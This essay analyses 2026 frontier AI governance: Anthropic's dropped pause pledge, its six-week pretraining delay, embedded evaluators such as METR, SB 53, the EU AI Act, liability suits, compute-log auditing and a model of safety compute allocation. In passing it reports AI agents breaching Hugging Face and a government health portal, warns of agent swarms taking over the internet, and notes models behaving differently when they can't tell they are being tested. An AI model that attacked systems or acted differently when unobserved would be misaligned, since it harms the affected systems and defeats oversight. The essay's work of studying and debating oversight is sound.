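Anthropic's original 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards did not depend on what rivals were doing.

Some evidence suggests that the policy influenced decisions when competition was close. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Other companies were hurrying out models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for nearly a week of tests, which he called "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. The team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay the policy caused was short, and Anthropic never had to decide whether to accept a longer one.

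Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise by that May. In 2023 it sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had defined ASL-4 in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 wording, and that its policy now described the abilities that would call for ASL-4. The newer policy still lacked the tests for early warning signs that the original had promised.

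The February 2026 revision changed much more. Anthropic justified it in writing by saying that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to hold back for safety only when it is in the lead. If rivals have strong safeguards, it plans at least to match them, but it allows itself to go ahead if it has made a considerable effort to match them and failed. Dawn (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as no longer committing to withhold potentially unsafe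 models "if someone else did it first".

If Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready and its nearest rival was three months behind, its 2023 policy would have required it to stop. Under the new policy, whether it must stop depends on whether Anthropic itself decides that three months counts as a lead. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this unclear case is probably the usual one.

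Anthropic also reviewed the old policy and found that it had led the company to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, but had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were. This is a reasonable argument for changing the policy but a weaker one for removing the promise to pause, which could have protected people from Anthropic's own models even if no other company copied it.

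A careful company could still have good reason not to promise to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gave an example. Suppose that building very powerful AI quickly has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The overall chance of it going well is then 60% if Anthropic stops, but 70% if Anthropic stays in the race and has an even chance of winning.

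That calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If it makes everyone hurry, and that takes 10 points off both chances, staying in also gives 60%, so racing gains the world nothing. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. The argument for dropping the promise therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured.

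### Calls to slow down and a stock market listing

In June, four months after changing its policy, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or halt it for a while, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, and neither company offered to stop development on its own.

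In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and pointed out that the letter asks for preparation, not for a slowdown now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of ability.

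The letter matters here mainly because valuable employees signed it, and they can put pressure on a company that has little will to spend on safety. But they asked for tools, which did not require an employer to give up anything, so staff could sign the letter, and a company could agree with it, at little sacrifice.

By September, Amodei had come to think that slowing down was worth real sacrifices. He said he had seen little point in it in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the models of the time, as they could from current ones. He was also worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers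 used the time for alignment work.

Even then, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI later made the same commitment, which is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

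Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and it published its listing documents on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought they made clear that the company would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, beyond letting evaluators in. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety.

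Going public can push a company to spend more or less on safety. Investors want growth, and Anthropic warned them that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic also warned that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders who believe that have a reason to want safety spending.

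Shareholders would also find it hard to force the founders to cut safety spending. Mowshowitz says the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share. The company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and was generating cash, so it didn't urgently need a new model to pay its bills.

### The six-week delay

Earlier pauses at both companies had mostly followed incidents, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models until its misuse filters improved, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

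Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most about a quarter of the American lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

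The loss is probably smaller than six weeks' progress, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Amodei expects that work to make up some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. The delay also benefits the company, since it is partly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft, which would be dangerous and would hurt Anthropic commercially. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones.

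The direct cost in sales also looks manageable. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $0.8 billion. The larger risk is that a rival uses the time to win customers who don't come back.

The rule about new models slows research less. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. Its researchers can still use the previous model for capabilities research. If the new model would speed up their work by 10%, a 14-day wait would set them back about a day and a half, and the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to require would set them back about six days. The delay would be large only if the new model were far better at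 research than the old one, which is also when a pause for checking would be most valuable.

The staff transfers may be a bigger sacrifice, because they have no end date. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and dozens had already moved "for the indefinite future". These employees had been making its models more capable. Anthropic hasn't said how large their former teams were, so outsiders can't tell whether it moved a tenth of their staff or half.

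Anthropic has held models back before, sometimes for longer:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | How close rivals were |
|---|---|---|
| The first version of Claude | About six months | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Nearly a week | Close, with other companies hurrying out models |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | About four months, February to June | Several months behind, by Amodei's account |
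| Pretraining of the next model, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Usually a few months apart at most |

The first example comes from Amodei, who told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic hadn't been sure the new technology was safe. The Mythos delay was probably the largest sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely lost "a significant chunk" of its lead because of it.

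Among the delays where the gap with its closest rival is known, the longest came when Anthropic thought it was well ahead. The delay that clearly came under close competition lasted less than a week. This fits the new policy, under which Anthropic holds back when it leads. The current delay is harder to classify, because Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge in late September but had struggled against OpenAI in the months before. If Anthropic was ahead when it decided to wait, outsiders can learn little from the delay about what it would do if it were level or behind.

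### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, and closed at $106.45, though the delay may not have caused the rise.

Investors had known about the delay for five weeks. Anthropic's listing documents disclosed that it had postponed pretraining of a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The essay added the new start date, the staff moves and the 14-day rule. Investors also had another possible reason to buy. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical customer of Anthropic writes that the share index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that follow those indexes to buy it. The shares were up only about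 7% that morning.

The rise is weak evidence that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, because it reflects one day's trading in a company that had been listed for eleven days. Investors might have been pleased by the delay, if they thought it made an accident or a theft less likely, or they might have ignored it. Telling these apart would require comparing Anthropic's price in the minutes before and after the essay with the prices of other AI companies, and allowing for the index funds.

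### Whether the sacrifices are real

People who take Anthropic's sacrifices seriously, such as RogerDearnaley, point out that it has moved researchers to safety work and improved its security, as well as announcing a date. The critic at Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement to investors would expose it to legal trouble.

But outsiders can't check the delay, because they haven't seen the original schedule and may not learn when pretraining begins. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would lose very little by delaying.

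Records of how Anthropic used its chips from November to January could answer this. If the chips were running post-training that the company had already planned, the delay was mostly a new label for that work. If the next model comes out as soon after its predecessor as earlier models did, that would suggest the same thing, but less clearly, because Anthropic's research is getting faster and could have made up for a real delay. The evaluators working inside Anthropic are in the best position to find out, if the company lets them see the schedules and publish what they learn.

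### Marketing or regulatory advantage

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people to obtain rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. The dispute was still going in August 2026, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

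The critic at Tech Trenches bases much of the case on timing. Anthropic's June warning came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, a coincidence that Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also mentions. Anthropic's November essay came eleven days after the listing and presented a delay as safety leadership, though the company had described that delay to investors as a risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The laws Amodei wants would also be easier for a rich company to comply with than for a smaller one trying to catch up.

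The timing is weak evidence, and the critic admits that it proves nothing. A company that releases a model every month or two and spends half the year preparing a listing will publish almost any warning close to a launch or a financing event. A warning can also be both sincere and good for business. Amodei openly describes using this overlap in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

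Anthropic made some sacrifices without publicity, which counts against the marketing explanation. It privately held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it froze changes to its training tasks in April but did not describe this until the end of August. But both accounts eventually improved its reputation, and both rely on what the company's own people said. Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice that gave Anthropic no advantage, such as keeping the delay after a rival released a clearly better model and Anthropic's shares fell. Support for rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors would also be hard to explain as marketing.

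### Whether the sacrifices are large enough

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement criticises Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause.

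The statement came out twelve days before Amodei's essay, so it wasn't a response to the staff moves or the 14-day rule. But its objection to racing applies to them too, since Anthropic still plans to build the next model. Responding to the essay, Mowshowitz similarly argued that copying the most careful company's standards won't make the others safe if those standards are still far too low, and that Anthropic's racing encourages its rivals to race.

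Amodei's estimate lends some support to this criticism. In September he hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment. The six-week delay is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. He does not present it as a substitute for an industry-wide slowdown, and he still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how the company would find out if he were wrong.

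A short delay could still be enough if the work done during it solves a specific problem. The best evidence would be outside evaluators confirming that the next model behaves much better than Mythos 5.2 in situations it can't recognise as tests. Extending the delay beyond January would also weaken the criticism, because Anthropic would be basing the date on the state of its safety work while its rivals kept going. If it starts in January without publishing what standard it met, outsiders won't be able to tell whether six weeks was enough or just the longest delay Anthropic would accept.

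## Can outside rules keep safety spending up after a model passes?

When Anthropic or OpenAI slows down, the company decides how long to wait and whether the wait has worked. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to limit that control. Outsiders could judge the tests, courts or regulators could make it more expensive to skip a safeguard, or a law could set how a developer uses some of its computing power, regardless of its test results.

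The earlier example shows roughly how strong a rule has to be. After the company passed the better test, the monitoring was worth $20 million to it but cost $30 million. To keep the monitoring in place, a rule has to make up that $10 million difference or leave the company no choice.

### Letting outsiders judge the test

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier developers, who would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, not only at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model for dangers in biology,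 hacking, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.

The power to block a model's release matters most when the developer has little will of its own to spend on safety. If outside testers told such a developer that its test was weak, it could still skip the monitoring. A regulator who counted everyone's losses could hold the model back until the developer installed the monitoring.

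OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer pointed to the company's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, which calls for common testing and independent assessment. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up a framework of that name and found a weakness in its central rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to test each model before release but could not stop the release. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Outside testers already complain that they get only days with a model, so CAISI would probably need many more staff before this rule slowed any developer down.

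Another of Lehane's proposals is better suited to the problem. He wants developers to have a legal duty to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to show that effective safeguards are in place. Under such a duty, a company could not drop its monitors after a clean test. He also announced support for two California bills that would help to create independent assessors. SB 813 sets out how organisations would qualify to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supports, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in models' abilities.

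### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company might notice if it switches off its monitors three months after a release, when a temporary tester would already be gone. This is the best argument for Amodei's third principle. He compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks.

Anthropic began giving METR access in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have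 less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

The first large test of these terms came within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement on trust. METR did at least publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

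OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look at alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it could notice if OpenAI monitored that run less than promised. But Sam Altman had pledged "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's staff are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must bring in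 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he too thought it had not kept Altman's promise.

Making evaluators independent is harder than giving them access. The companies choose who reviews them and can choose someone else next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator can also come to depend on a company for access, as Lawrence Chan said of pre-release testers. There are also few alternative evaluators. METR works inside both companies,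 and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on pacing, discussed its "monopoly on trust". If licensing rules like those in the California bills produced more evaluators, and a regulator assigned them, a company would have less power over its evaluators.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that a team of six will spend much of its time keeping up with documents and that some things will go unreviewed. Safeguards that protect a model after it passes its tests are likely candidates, because nothing has gone wrong to draw attention to them.

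### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns. It does not set a level of safety that a model must reach or list safeguards that a developer must have. The law mainly requires disclosure, but the state can also penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework.

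New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York law already require published test summaries, safety frameworks and system cards. It proposes also requiring independent evaluators and regular reports on a company's overall risk.

The European Union goes further by requiring safeguards as well as disclosure. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they write the standard for "acceptable" themselves. A developer whose model has passed its tests can therefore conclude that the model needs few safeguards and still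 follow the Code.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must disclose | Framework, model reports, internal-use risks, critical incidents | Documentation and model reports to regulators, serious incidents |
| What safeguards they must have | Those in their own published framework | Enough to reduce systemic risks, plus protection against theft |
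| Who decides how much is enough | The developer | The developer first, and then the European Commission can challenge it |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more |

The difference in fines could change the company's decision in the example. A $1 million fine alone would not persuade it to buy the monitoring, even if the state were certain to notice, because the company needs to face a $10 million loss before skipping the monitoring is no better than buying it. A company with $50 billion in sales could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, and it would be worth spending up to $15 million to avoid even a 1% chance of that fine.

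These laws also give developers a reason to promise little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company may submit one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also separates its legal document from its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Companies have good reasons to keep their legal text narrow, but the commitments outside it are then the easiest to drop after a model passes. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. Amodei's answer is to have outsiders audit the reports, but that depends on how good the auditors are.

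Even rules that only require disclosure have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library service RubyGems. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU about its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks the gaps may be partly due to an unclear definition in the reporting duty. If companies do not report incidents, regulators lose the best evidence that a passed test missed something.

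The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would make the California and New York approach federal law. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that it includes an emergency power to shut systems down but no requirement to bring catastrophic risk below any set level. Amodei has said that transparency laws, which Anthropic long supported, are not enough.

### Raising the cost of skipping a safeguard

Liability makes a company pay for harm to other people, which raises the loss it expects from an accident. In the example, an accident costs the company $500 million and outsiders another $1,500 million. If courts made the company pay a sixth of the outsiders' loss, the monitoring would be worth its $30 million cost even after the model passed the better test. If installing the monitoring also delayed the release by a month, at a cost of $40 million, the company would have to pay five-sixths of the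 outsiders' loss for the monitoring to be worth it.

A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability deters less as the possible harm grows. Liability also usually depends on fault. Amodei wants companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and he would not accept compliance with AI legislation as a defense. But a passed test is probably the first thing a company would show a court as evidence of care. Liability would keep safeguards in place after a model passes only if companies expected the court to ask how good the test was.

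David Sacks has answered calls for pacing by pointing to product liability, and *ModelTalk* discussed whether liability would be enough. Amodei thinks liability and regulation are both necessary. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, which is a serious problem if the harm is losing control of an AI system.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, testing how far existing law reaches. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. A company that expected to lose those profits would gain nothing by cutting safeguards. The suit relies on public nuisance, an old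 doctrine about endangering the public, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If he wins on that point, companies will have reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

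### Spending that does not depend on the test

Amodei's proposed speed limit would apply regardless of test results. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under his fifth principle, which does depend on tests, regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power but proposes no thresholds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly proposes that once automated AI research passes a threshold, the government encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

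If a rule applies only above a threshold, it again depends on test results. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would have reason to test less thoroughly. Because chips are easier to count, AI Futures Project has proposed rules on how companies divide their compute, including a minimum share for customers.

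The most detailed plan for checking compliance with such rules is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The plan starts with a log of every job on a company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data. When a model is answering questions, the entry includes the number of tokens and usually a transcript.

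The company then converts different chips into a common unit, estimates how much compute was idle, and sorts the rest into capabilities work and everything else. Work counts as capabilities work if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also helps with safety. This strict definition stops a company from relabelling capabilities research as alignment.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want it to go first into a company's SB 53 framework and then into its financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more serious penalties. They expect a chief executive who had to publish such figures would have staff check them carefully.

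In one example, a company with no limit on its pace puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% of its compute serves customers.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research, misuse filters and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

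Customers get 32 of the 46 points that leave capabilities research. The scheme would keep a developer from using a passed test as a reason to expand its next training run, but it would not by itself make the developer use the freed compute for safety.

The scheme could enforce a ceiling on capabilities research much better than a small minimum for safety research, because its measurements are imprecise. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. They worry most about compute rented outside the logged system and capabilities research disguised as something else, both of which can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. With additional auditing, they think they could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 20% on capabilities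 research might be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But their sample disclosure shows only 4% going to non-capabilities research, which is less than the error.

### Who should give up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra compute for safety should come from. Gan models a single developer whose AI advances in 18 months from automating coding to outperforming top experts at everything. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

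Danger accumulates with each month that a model of a given ability exists and with each gain in ability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). If H is the total danger accumulated over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this chance at 75% at full speed, so H is about 1.39.

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

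½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)

where s is the share of compute spent on safety. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then minimises the danger under two limits. No level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents a rival about a year behind, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The value of service rises with the square root of compute, so compute can fall by a larger percentage than value. Customers' share of compute can drop from 45% to 35.2% and still give them 88.5% of the value. Moving those 9.8 points to safety raises its share to 14.8%, which makes learning about 36% faster and lowers the chance of catastrophe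 to 57.7%.

The same safety budget does more good when spent early, because what the company learns in the first months reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less when the company diverts their compute to safety early, while its models are weaker and it has fewer chips.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
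| Constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14%. In both cases the accumulated danger, H, falls by a little under half. The model produces that reduction, but the 75% and 25% are inputs Gan chose. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present either number as an estimate.

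The size of the reduction depends mainly on how productive safety research is. Gan set this by judging that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, or 25% to 10% from the lower starting point. If a year of safety work would achieve less than that, the reduction would be smaller. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge stays useful as models grow stronger, that safety research does not itself make AI more capable, and that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level. When Gan drops the last assumption and lets the danger continue, a fixed rule with the same service budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

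In the main version, taking the extra safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. The developer eventually finishes that research and gives the compute to customers, so slowing the research delays this benefit. The result reverses if research takes more than about 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be lower.

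Gan's plan also needs records of compute use that companies do not keep. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as a single pool, and its estimate that safety took about 6% of research compute rests on rough labels from one week. Logs like Dean and Larsen's would help, though an error of 6 points would be large compared with a planned increase of 9.8. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, commits them to monitor their models and use independent auditors, but it does not set an amount of compute for safety.

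Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes a more drastic plan. It begins with a period of safety learning during which customers get no service. It then gives 40.1% of compute to safety, 38.9% to customers and 21% to research, and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Few companies would do this voluntarily, and few governments would order it on the basis of a model.

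### Rules that suit the largest firms

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture applies to most of these proposals, since rich companies can afford auditors, lawyers and delays that would ruin small ones. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at frontier labs would let those labs write the rules and keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

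Lehane replies that the rules should apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories and not to startups. He adds that frontier companies already set their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. This is a better answer to the worry about small firms far from the frontier than to the worry about a firm trying to reach it, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a competitor.

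How much a rule favours the leaders depends on its design. A fixed bill for audits is hardest on the smallest company that has to pay it, while a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research scales with company size. Amodei's waiting period would burden whichever company had just built a much stronger model. That will often be Anthropic, so the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that a rule should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers or create a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

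Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. The FRONTIER Act shows why this matters, because it would give enforcement to one official in the Commerce Department and permanently bar states from passing their own rules. If that official lost interest, Mowshowitz wrote, no one else could enforce the law. Amodei would instead make federal law a minimum and let states go further.

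### Agreeing to slow down together

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits among themselves, but competition law makes this risky. Courts can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as illegal, whatever its purpose. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling some of the coordination he wants "legally challenging".

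A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would remove the need for an agreement. Until such a law exists, companies can pause on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but a company that pauses alone can't count on its rivals to follow. Agreeing on safety practices is also probably less risky for them than agreeing on speed. Lehane wants developers to begin with common standards for monitoring, "with or without government support". Such standards would help after a model passes a test if they required monitoring to continue, but they wouldn't stop a developer from using the result to start a larger training run sooner.

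### Rivals abroad

National rules do not bind foreign developers, and neither the US nor China seems eager for an international limit. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down and that Xi Jinping described it as a "Cold War playbook". By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and that he told Amodei blog posts are nice but laws are better.

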